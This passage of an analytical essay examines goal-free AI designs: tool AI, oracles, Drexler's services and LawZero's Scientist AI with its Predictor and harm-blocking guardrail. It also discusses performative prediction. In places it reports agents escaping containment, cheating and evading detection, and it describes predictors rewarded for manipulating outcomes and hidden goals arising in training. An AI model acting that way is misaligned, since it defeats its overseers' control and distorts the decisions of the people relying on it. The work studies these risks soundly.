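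An instrumentalist can say that a chatbot's slant is its makers' speech, just as a party newspaper's slant belongs to its publishers and not to the paper and ink. American law leans toward this view. Fisher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has treated companies' content moderation decisions as protected speech. The order's exception for disclosed judgements also fits this view, because it lets developers take sides if users can tell.

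It is hard to say what OpenAI was expressing when its model named Democrats in 97% of races, because the company says ChatGPT shouldn't lean in any direction. And when answers lean left for one user and right for another, they don't express any single opinion the company could hold. An instrumentalist can reply that a publisher is responsible for what it prints, even if it never meant to say it. That reply explains well who is responsible for the slant, but an instrumentalist who makes it gives up the claim that the slant expresses something the makers value.

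On Kroes and van de Poel's account, a model embodies even-handedness, as a dike embodies safety, if it treats both sides alike because its developers trained it to. Successful training of this kind therefore gives the model a value rather than making it value-free. An unintended slant would not count as embodied. The order has a similar gap, because its rule for developers covers only judgements they encode intentionally. An affordance theorist would look at what users can do. The paired prompts come close to measuring this, since they show whether a Republican and a Democrat who each want a good essay are equally able to get one.

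A mediation theorist would ask how these answers affect the reader, which none of the developers' tests measure. In the experiments on chatbots, even accurate summaries could shift people's opinions, and a balanced format may do so too. Suppose a hospital manager asks why so few Black patients are getting extra care, and the chatbot gives five sentences to people who blame the score and five to people who defend it. The manager may then see the gap as a political controversy, though the hospital could check it in its own records.

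## Tool AI, oracle AI and Scientist AI: the case for building systems without goals

Governments want neutral chatbots so that software won't take sides in politics. Some researchers want AI without goals because they expect AI to become far more capable than people, and they fear that a capable system with goals would deceive its users, acquire resources and resist being switched off. These steps help with almost any goal, but a system without goals would have no reason to take them.

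Several proposals since 2012 aim to get the benefits of very capable AI without that danger. Some remove the system's goals, while others only limit what it can do or how broad its task is.

### Tools, oracles and services

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). The institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent safe goals, and Karnofsky thought it had overlooked the easier option of building a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than people do but has no goal of getting anyone anywhere. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

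In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity *P*, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool describes it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If *P* were the number of emergency admissions that the hospital's programme prevents, a tool would list the patients who should get places and explain why, while an agent would enrol them and book the nurses. An instrumentalist should like the tool design, because people choose *P* and decide whether to act.

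Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied a month later. He argued that Google Maps is a misleading example because everyone knows what makes a route good. A general planner would need to understand what its user wants, model the world, search an enormous number of possible plans and explain the one it picked. Karnofsky had not said how any of these parts would work, and a mistake in one of them could produce a harmful plan. If the plan had thousands of steps in a science that people don't yet understand, nobody could check it the way a driver can check that a route ends in the right town.

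Karnofsky's distinction still holds despite this reply, but it offers less protection than it seemed to. For patients in the middle band, the hospital staff had a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since a doctor made the final decision. But the score was a poor guide to who was sickest, and a doctor who saw only the number couldn't tell that it was.

An oracle AI is different from a tool AI, although people often treat the two as the same. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition limits the system's actions but leaves open whether it has goals. An oracle could have the goal of being right, or of being switched on again. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

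Eric Drexler proposed a third approach in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He doubted that very capable AI had to be a single agent. Companies mostly develop software for particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and each task ends when the user has the result. Drexler argued that a large collection of such services, including some that help develop new ones, could do whatever people might want from a superintelligent agent. Some services might pursue goals within their task, but none would need long-term plans for the world. People would apply their own values when they chose the tasks and combined the results.

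The case for building systems without goals is weakest when such systems are combined. A hospital might buy one service to predict illness, another to schedule nurses and a third to write letters to patients. If it connects them so that each passes its output to the next, patients get or lose places without anyone deciding that they should, even though each service still does only its own job.

### The objection from usefulness

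The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people won't stick to such limits, because agents are more useful. Someone has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a company that lets its software act will be faster and cheaper than a competitor that doesn't. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations are worth the time and when to look something up, and can learn to make these choices better.

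The prediction about what companies would build has held up well, since agents are now widely sold. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention AI that autonomously found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They accept that, in theory, very capable AI need not be agentic. But they argue that slow and expensive human feedback pushes developers towards autonomy, and they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents.

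Usefulness doesn't make agents safe, however. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio wrote that agents had recently escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Gwern's argument explains why people would build such agents anyway.

The claim that agents learn better is harder to assess. A system that never acts is at some disadvantage. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, their proposed system will average over both without seeking an experiment to decide between them. But a scientist can use the system's probabilities to choose an experiment. Suppose theories A and B are equally likely. One experiment would give a positive result with a probability of 90% if A is true and 10% if B is true, while for another the probabilities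 are 60% and 40%. On average, the first experiment provides 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right and the second only 0.03. A few lines of ordinary software can calculate this without an agent. Somebody still has to run the experiment, so this will usually be slower than letting an agent do everything.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which sets out the plan behind LawZero, lists three uses for a Scientist AI. It could help human scientists, help researchers build smarter AI more safely, and serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Because the guardrail works on agents, the plan gives a system without goals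 a role even if Gwern is right and the market is full of agents.

### What the Predictor estimates

LawZero's names for the parts of Scientist AI have changed. The February 2025 proposal had a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions. Fornasiere and colleagues described a generator and an estimator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the most technical account, calls the corresponding parts the Explainer and the Predictor.

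The Predictor takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives 0.05 as a sample output for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model instead calculates the probability of each possible next word. If most people who write about a subject are wrong, the most likely next words will be wrong too.

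The target for the Predictor is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability a perfect reasoner would assign after starting with some initial beliefs and taking account of all the data. The initial beliefs, or prior, cover every causal model of the world that someone could write down as a program, and they favour short programs over long ones. If *P*₀ is the prior and *D* the dataset, the target for a statement *y* in context *x* is

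*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*).

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because there are too many models. LawZero would train a neural network to approximate it, using a measure of error that is zero only when the network matches the posterior everywhere. More computing power should therefore bring the Predictor closer to the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contrasts this with current systems, which, according to some experiments, become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

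The Predictor can answer at once or work through explanations first. In the slower mode, the Explainer proposes statements that might bear on the question, such as the steps of a possible proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. The final answer averages over several sets of these statements. Fornasiere and colleagues allow the Explainer to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally.

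Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it approximates the posterior without regard to the effects of its answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are thin, the prior is bad or the network had too little computing power. They argue that with enough computation it will rarely give a confident answer when the posterior is uncertain. It may still give overconfident answers to some rare questions.

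### Keeping claims apart from facts

People write text to persuade, entertain or sell as well as to inform, so a system that learns to imitate text may pick up its writers' goals along with their mistakes. LawZero's remedy is contextualisation, which rewrites the training data to distinguish "someone claimed *x*" from "*x*". Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

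The record that the Flat Earth Society made a claim in 2025 is true even though the claim is false. Even "Hello!" is recorded as a fact about who said it. Moral claims are handled the same way, so the data would record that a certain person called torture wrong and leave open whether moral claims can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues say that even if they can be, the system is not guaranteed to reach the moral truth.

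The truth of a claim then becomes something for the Predictor to infer. Suppose that, before anyone has reported on a drug, the chance that it works is 50%. A certain journal would report that it works 80% of the time if it does and 40% of the time if it doesn't. After such a report, the probability is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%.

If a manufacturer's brochure has a 90% chance of praising a drug whether or not the drug works, its praise is no evidence that the drug works. A thousand copies add no evidence, but they could easily sway a system that learns which sentences are common.

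The Explainer has to include "*x* is true" among its possible explanations whenever the data include somebody's claim that *x*, so that the Predictor learns to judge claims as well as record them. Bengio and colleagues expect that the factual explanation will usually be favoured, because one fact can account for many reports by people who have never met. They call this an assumption to test. Researchers could ask about the same claim both as a fact and as something somebody said, reword it or ask about its opposite, and check that the answers are consistent.

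This way of treating evidence could help with the hospital's problem. The hospital's accounts show spending, but how ill a patient is has to be inferred. Suppose half the patients in every area are seriously ill. Where clinics are easy to reach, 20% of seriously ill patients and 80% of the others have low spending, so a patient with low spending has a 20% chance of being seriously ill. Where clinics are hard to reach, the figures are 60% and 90%, so a patient with the same low spending has a 40% chance. A Predictor that had learned how access affects spending would give these two patients different probabilities. It could learn this only if the data contained enough evidence about access, and somebody would still have to define "seriously ill".

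### Training that ignores consequences

Trying to predict accurately can create a reason to interfere with the outcome. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in the World Cup who wants to predict how his team will do. One way to be right is to predict that it will lose and then play badly. A very capable predictor with some influence over events could do the same if its training rewarded forecasts that came true.

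Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that reward. The network learns only from how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of past records. Its developers must not reward it for the effects of its answers or choose between versions of it by how well they did after release, which rules out reinforcement learning from results in the world. The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, because they are part of how the world works, though forecasts that change what they forecast raise further problems. If people observe what an answer led to, they can add the observation to the data for a later training run as one more record to explain.

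Bengio and colleagues also state this requirement mathematically, as a symmetry. The prior treats some future outcomes as exactly alike, such as heads and tails on a coin that nobody has tossed yet. If training favoured one Predictor over an equally accurate one because releasing it would lead to more heads, swapping the labels on the coin would reverse which one it favoured. Training is consequence-invariant if no such swap changes it. They prove that the ideal posterior has this symmetry.

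The symmetry gives no protection where the prior already treats two outcomes differently. Bengio and colleagues also admit that the symmetry is hard to certify by watching a system's behaviour. They suggest that developers could meet at least the informal requirement by splitting the training error into a part about the past and a part about the future, and blocking the future part from changing the network's estimates about the past. They haven't shown that this satisfies the mathematical version.

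The Predictor would start from random settings, unlike systems that developers adapt from an existing language model. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a random network has no coherent goals, since a lasting goal requires many coordinated choices that are unlikely to arise by chance. The ideal posterior at the end of training has no goals either, so the danger is that the network might develop them during training.

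### When the system withholds an answer

The Predictor would answer a question about making poison as readily as one about rain. Ordinary software around it, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, decides what to release. Before it releases an answer, it has the Predictor estimate the probability of some harmful event *H* in two cases, one where the answer goes out and one where it doesn't. It then compares the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). If

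log-odds of *H* with the answer − log-odds of *H* without it ≥ α,

the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction".

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will, and a 30% chance that releasing this number will lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, an increase of about 3.75 in the log-odds. The Scaffold would withhold the answer under a log-odds threshold of 0.7, which blocks any answer that at least roughly doubles the odds.

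The measure is relative, so an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million counts about the same as one that raises it from 33% to 50%. Designers therefore need to choose α with the kind of harm in mind. They also have to define *H*, which Bengio and colleagues call a normative decision for people to make. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human interests. They add that their own definition need not be perfect, because it is used only in the guardrail and in the analysis.

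The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safer than giving one, which may be false in the hospital. If the system withholds a patient's score, that patient may not get a nurse. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where abstaining carries a risk need a separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, each stays well below a threshold of 0.7. But if the increases add, the total is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and turns a risk of 1 in 10,000 into one of about 1.5%. The safety argument therefore includes a second limit, on the total extra risk from everything the system releases.

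### What the theorem bounds

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H*, compared with never answering anything, by more than the second limit. The theorem says that at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

All the Predictors that random settings could produce can be sorted into groups whose members have about the same training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

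The proof is short, and Bengio and colleagues say that it is only algebra, assuming *C* exists. The argument depends mainly on the claim that both numbers are small. They consider harms that no single mistake could cause. For example, a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

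They warn that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. It shouldn't, because a Predictor that wrongly believed flattery to be harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes for that reason alone. If one Predictor in a thousand in some group held that belief, *R* would be at least one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues allow that dangerous Predictors could be much more common than they expect if the training error hardly penalises the harmful errors.

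Consequence-invariance gives a reason to expect *C* to be small, because training never receives a signal that points towards harm. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if they shared some feature that it rewards. Researchers cannot calculate either number directly in practice, but they could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, though finding none would not prove it.

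A simpler result does not depend on the claim about *C*. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so it becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result does not apply to a Predictor whose training stops early, as all real training does.

### What the argument assumes and leaves out

The case for safety depends on small values of *C* and *R*, training that ignores consequences, and a prior and dataset that nobody has arranged to steer the results. It also depends on the ideal posterior being safe behind the guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues say one must check or assume for each use. The separate case for accuracy depends on the Predictor interpreting questions as people intend them and converging on the posterior for the questions people actually ask.

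The posterior may be mistaken about the world. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, so a hazard that left no trace in the data would not count as a hazard. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a question their theorems leave open.

Fornasiere and colleagues put several other things out of scope, including misuse, where people use honest answers to do harm. They would restrict access to the system, and they suggest that two rules might be enough to make a public version safe. Users could ask only about facts, and they could not ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. Taken strictly, the second rule would also stop a doctor from asking whether a patient is likely to take her medicine.

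The argument also doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which would be the main worry in most hospitals. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did harm without any hidden goal, so proving that a Predictor has no hidden goals would not have revealed the problem.

Finally, the argument does not cover agents that developers build around the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact. This is a large exclusion, since LawZero hopes agents will be among the main things its system guards. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says that it is now researching agentic extensions, and that the published case rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee.

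### What exists so far

Most of this is still a design. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualisation must achieve but give no finished method. They report proofs and arguments but no test of a trained Predictor. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way and planned to test each component as they went. In July LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. In November Be Giant still described the system as under construction.

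Bengio and colleagues suggest an early test that could be cheaper than building the whole system. They propose taking an existing language model and training it further on contextualised data with LawZero's objective. If the model became more honest or reasoned better than the original, that would be evidence for the approach. However, it would start with whatever goals it had absorbed from ordinary text.

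### Is an answerer an agent?

Genewein and colleagues doubt that limiting a system to answering questions stops it from being an agent. An oracle's answers affect the world in which later questions are asked, so they describe it as an agent whose actions are texts. It has less control than a robot and can do less at a time. But even if its only goal is to minimise its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to steer users towards questions with predictable answers.

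The second incentive is that a system trying to lower its average penalty over all future questions would benefit from discouraging people from asking about anything uncertain. With the usual logarithmic penalty, a well-calibrated answer has an expected penalty of 0.69 if the event in question has a 50% chance, and 0.06 if the chance is 99%.

Part of this dispute is about what the words "action" and "agent" mean. If every output that affects the world is an action, the hospital's score is an agent whose actions are numbers, and a thermometer is nearly one too. On LawZero's scale, an answerer without goals is hardly an agent, so the substantive question is whether the incentive exists.

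Bengio and colleagues give a good but limited reply to worries of this kind. The Predictor's training never includes future errors. Its questions and records are fixed before training begins, so it can't lower its penalty by changing what users ask or what happens to them. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long plan harder to carry out, though the Scaffold may include earlier questions in its context.

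The reply works better for a single training run than for a product with many versions. Suppose a company releases two Predictors and keeps the one whose forecasts came true more often, or the one that attracted more customers. It has selected a Predictor for its consequences, which the design forbids, even though nobody changed the training software. Companies routinely choose between products this way. LawZero's case therefore depends on how developers behave as well as on how the network learns. Bengio and colleagues do require developers to choose between versions using only measures based on the fixed data.

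### Goals that nobody asked for

Another worry is that goals might arise inside the network even though training never rewards them. Researchers have long argued that almost any lasting goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gain resources, and this might include the goal of predicting well. A network might also develop a different goal because pursuing it happened to produce accurate answers during training.

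In LawZero's design, contextualisation should stop the Predictor from imitating the goals of the people whose writing it learns from, because the Predictor treats their words as evidence about them. Consequence-invariance should prevent training from rewarding attempts to influence the world. LawZero says the resulting system would not flatter or scheme, but would not be virtuous either. The Predictor could estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle without caring about the principle.

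People might still detect a goal that arose by accident, because in its slower mode the Predictor has to reason through statements in ordinary language, which they can read. An explanation that only looked plausible would tend to contain inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

These checks work only for what the system can put into words. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in its explanations, and that their design only partly solves the problem of finding them. As a last defence, they argue that a hidden goal could do serious harm only by making the Predictor understate many risks in a coordinated way, and that such Predictors are extremely rare. This is the claim that *C* and *R* are small, so anyone who doubts the theorem's assumptions has the same reason to doubt this defence.

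## When a prediction changes what it predicts

Even a Predictor with no hidden goals may have to choose between answers, because some questions have more than one correct answer. Suppose a bank's software estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the chance of default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

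The idea is older than machine learning. Sociologists have written about self-fulfilling prophecies, forecasts that make themselves come true, since at least the 1940s. A forecast can also make itself false. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of drivers who hear that a road will be congested and take another one. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasts were invalid in general because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Three later scholars replied that a forecaster can, in principle, account for the effect of publishing the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the subject that shares its main title with Perdomo and colleagues' paper, describes their reply.

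A forecast is self-consistent if it is still right after people have reacted to it. If *f*(*p*) is the chance of the event once somebody has published the forecast *p*, the condition is

*p* = *f*(*p*).

The resulting chance can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. So if *f* has no jumps, the chance must equal the forecast at some point from 0% to 100%.

If *f* does jump, there may be no self-consistent forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In this example, distancing always keeps cases low, and there are always many cases without it. Any forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because it leads to distancing, and any other forecast is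 wrong because it doesn't. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common wherever people act on a threshold. The hospital's cut-off at the 97th percentile is one such threshold.

### A bank run with two correct forecasts

A jump can also make several forecasts self-consistent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. In a simplified version, if the published forecast is below 50%, most depositors leave their money in the bank and the chance of a run is 10%. If the forecast is 50% or more, many rush to withdraw and the chance is 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would therefore both be right.

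The two forecasts also have the same expected log loss:

−0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.325.

A forecaster therefore can't use accuracy to choose between them. Calibration doesn't help either, because each forecast would match the share of such banks that went on to suffer runs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions that shape outcomes, but warns that these predictions are not always desirable.

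Now suppose that a high forecast makes the chance of a run 95% instead of 90%. The self-consistent forecasts are 10% and 95%, and the second has the lower expected loss, about 0.199, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. If developers reward the predictor for the accuracy of its published forecasts, training will favour the forecast that makes a run likely, even if nobody wanted the bank to fail.

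*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group, their survival may get worse because they no longer receive the treatment, and nobody would notice if ECMO had improved enough to save more of them.

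Suppose that 20% of these patients would survive with ECMO and 5% without it. Both figures are self-consistent forecasts, but the 5% forecast has the lower expected loss, 0.199 compared with 0.500. A hospital that checked the 5% forecast against its own records would find it accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) warns about medical models of this kind.

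The ECMO case illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites research on a real market, involving the property company Zillow, whose price predictions directly affect what houses sell for. But showing that a forecast moved a price is easier than showing that a different forecast would also have come true.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

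Developers usually train and test forecasters with a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, which gives the best expected score for reporting what one believes. This guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that when it does, a proper rule can reward experts for manipulating the world. Human forecasters may face a similar temptation. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) argues that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, create powerful incentives to corrupt information.

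Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring report is usually not self-consistent. In their version of the bank run, the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Yet under log loss, a forecaster does best by announcing about 97%, which raises the chance to only about 94%. The exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes the run so much more predictable that the forecaster still gets a better score.

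Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that bring the highest-scoring report arbitrarily close to self-consistency, provided there is a limit on how sharply people react. Such rules must penalise the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a predictor trained with them might be much worse at judging chances near 50% than near two thirds. When several forecasts are self-consistent, the rules still favour either the highest or the lowest. If there are three possible outcomes, such as no run, a small run and a collapse, no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small.

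Another approach is to treat people's reaction as fixed while choosing the best forecast, then observe the new reaction and repeat. Developers do something like this whenever they retrain a model on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model changes people's behaviour only a little.

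In the first bank example, the forecast settles after one update. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 30%, the chance of a run is 10%, so the next forecast is 10% and stays there. If it starts with 60%, the next forecast is 90% and stays there. The method rewards neither result, but the starting forecast determines whether a run is likely.

Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if people respond in a given way. In their Covid-19 example, the forecaster can predict many cases without distancing and few with it. This forecast is right whatever the officials decide about distancing, because it affects cases only through their decision. It also leaves that decision to them.

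This is less useful to the newspaper. A forecast of what will happen if the government guarantees deposits would still influence depositors who read it. The newspaper could make its forecast conditional on what depositors do, but depositors already know there will be a run if everyone rushes to withdraw.

### Answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which has no incentive to influence its readers. Each time it answers a question, there is a small chance that nobody will see the answer. If that happens, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. It therefore scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

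The outcome if nobody reads a prediction may differ from the outcome when people do read it. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30% if the newspaper doesn't print a prediction. The oracle predicts 30%, and printing that figure lowers the chance to 10%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same problem in a simulation with 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. During training, the oracle's error fell to zero on unread answers but not on published ones.

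When a prediction serves as a warning, its ability to change the outcome is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will lead them to prevent what is predicted. Similarly, a hospital wants to know how ill a patient will become without extra care, and hopes that giving the care will keep the prediction from coming true.

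But the oracle can learn only from cases in which nobody reads its answer. The hospital would have to hide some patients' scores from the staff, and some of those patients might miss out on care. Somebody would have to decide how many patients' scores to hide.

### Asking what each answer would do

LawZero's proposal draws on this work but does not depend on hiding real answers. During training, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask the Predictor only questions such as "what would the chance of a run be if you answered *q*?", for different values of *q*. In the first bank example, the correct answer is 10% for every *q* below 50% and 90% for every *q* of 50% or more. Each question has only one correct answer, so the Predictor does not choose among several. Because training is consequence-invariant, the Predictor also gets no reward for the effects of its answers.

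Fornasiere and colleagues admit that making these replies accurate is an open problem. A new system has few records of how people react to its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which predictions have effects and adding the results to the training data.

The Scaffold around the Predictor then has to choose which number to release. It looks for a *q* that the Predictor would still give as its prediction if *q* were released. If there is none, it can release the number that comes closest. In the Covid-19 example that number is 50%, which is still 50 percentage points off. In the bank example two numbers qualify, so the Scaffold needs a way to choose between them.

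Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing a forecast without considering the consequences, for example by picking the one that commits least about the future. A natural measure of this is entropy, the uncertainty a forecast leaves open, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The entropy of a self-consistent forecast equals its expected log loss, so by this measure LawZero's rule picks the self-consistent forecast with the highest expected loss, while a reward for results favours the one with the lowest.

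The table applies to the two versions of the bank run and to a third, in which a low forecast makes the chance of a run 1% and a high forecast makes it 60%.

| Self-consistent forecasts | Expected log loss | Reward for results favours | Committing least picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 0.325 and 0.325 | Neither | Neither |
| 10% and 95% | 0.325 and 0.199 | 95% | 10% |
| 1% and 60% | 0.056 and 0.673 | 1% | 60% |

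LawZero's rule doesn't determine which forecast to give in the first version. In the second it selects 10%, which also happens to protect the bank. In the third it selects the forecast that makes a run sixty times as likely. This is a drawback of ignoring consequences, though ignoring them does prevent the system from steering events towards an outcome it prefers.

Bengio and colleagues also let the Scaffold consider consequences, as long as its criteria are explicit and people audit them. For example, it could choose the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm. If the designers count a bank run as the harm, this rule picks the lower forecast in all three versions. But if the bank is already insolvent, a run now might do less damage than letting it take more deposits, so the designers have to decide which harm they mean.

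Withholding the forecast is also a choice that affects the risk of a run. If the chance of a run is 30% when the newspaper prints nothing, withholding the forecast is riskier than printing 10% and safer than printing 90%.

### Who chooses the forecast

If the developers reward a predictor based on what happens after its predictions are published, the system itself can acquire a preference. In the second version of the example, it would favour the bank run even if all its developers hoped the bank would survive. That preference would make the system goal-directed by LawZero's definition.

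In LawZero's design, the Predictor has no such preference, so the rule in the Scaffold determines the choice. If that rule picks the less harmful forecast, its designers have deliberately built in a value, which the software applies whoever is using the system. Designers who use a rule that commits least are trying not to favour any outcome, but they still have to decide that avoiding influence matters more than avoiding a run, because in the third version they can't do both.

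When the rule ends in a tie, as in the first version, the newspaper's editor has to choose. The editor can print 10%, 90% or nothing, or explain that both forecasts are correct, though readers would react to that too. If the editor prints 90% and the bank fails, the editor can't defend the choice by saying the forecast was accurate, because a forecast of 10% would have been just as accurate.

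## What each view implies for tool and oracle strategies

An instrumentalist would hold the editor responsible for choosing between two correct forecasts, and would also hold responsible anyone who acts on the output of a system without goals. Tool AI and oracle AI suit this view because they leave the decisions to people. The other views also accept that removing a system's goals removes a danger. They differ on how much danger remains, who should be responsible for it and what to test.

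| View | What removing goals achieves | Danger that remains | Who answers for it | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentalist | The system stays a tool | Misuse and error | Makers, buyers and users | Accuracy and access |
| Design, by intention | No hidden goal competes with the designers' aims | The design fails to further safety or fairness | Designers, who must also redesign | Results against design records |
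| Design, by affordance | Harm requires someone else to act | Harmful abilities that users gain, useful ones they lose | Suppliers and the places that use the system | What users can do, at each place |
| Mediation and co-production | The system doesn't steer towards an outcome of its own | Narrower questions and too much deference | Designers, users and institutions together | What people ask and how they judge, over time |

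A few writers have connected the philosophy of technology to AI safety, and their arguments are relevant to the entries that are open to dispute.

### Misuse and error

Instrumentalists have the most to gain from systems without goals. A system that prefers some outcomes to others comes close to having values by Pitt's own definition, as Swoboda and Lauwaert argued about AlphaGo. For instrumentalists, a system without such preferences is just a tool, and it can do harm only through misuse or error. The remaining tasks are to check its accuracy, decide who gets access and make laws for its users.

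Removing an AI system's goals also removes one excuse its developer could give for harm. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports a charge by Gebru and Torres that developers benefit when people treat "misaligned" AI as a danger to human survival, because it helps them evade accountability. A company whose agent breaks into a computer can blame the AI for behaving in ways the company didn't intend. A company whose system only answers questions can't say that, but it can say, for example, that it only supplied a number and a hospital made the decision. The maker of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied said something close to this.

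Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argue that no technology of scale is value-neutral, because each makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. An instrumentalist can accept this, since it is a claim about effects. It is harder to avoid their practical conclusion that technologists, who can foresee some of these effects, bear some responsibility for them and should ask early on whether to develop the technology at all. A policy that relied only on laws for users would place too little responsibility on the people who know the system best.

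### Safety that designers have to achieve

On van de Poel's account, a system embodies safety only if people designed it for safety and the design does further safety. A system without goals can fail either condition, just as the hospital's score failed to embody fair treatment. To tell which condition failed, an inspector needs records of the designers' intentions. LawZero's papers record these intentions in unusual detail. They show that the designers of Scientist AI intend it to be safe, but only a finished system could show whether they succeeded.

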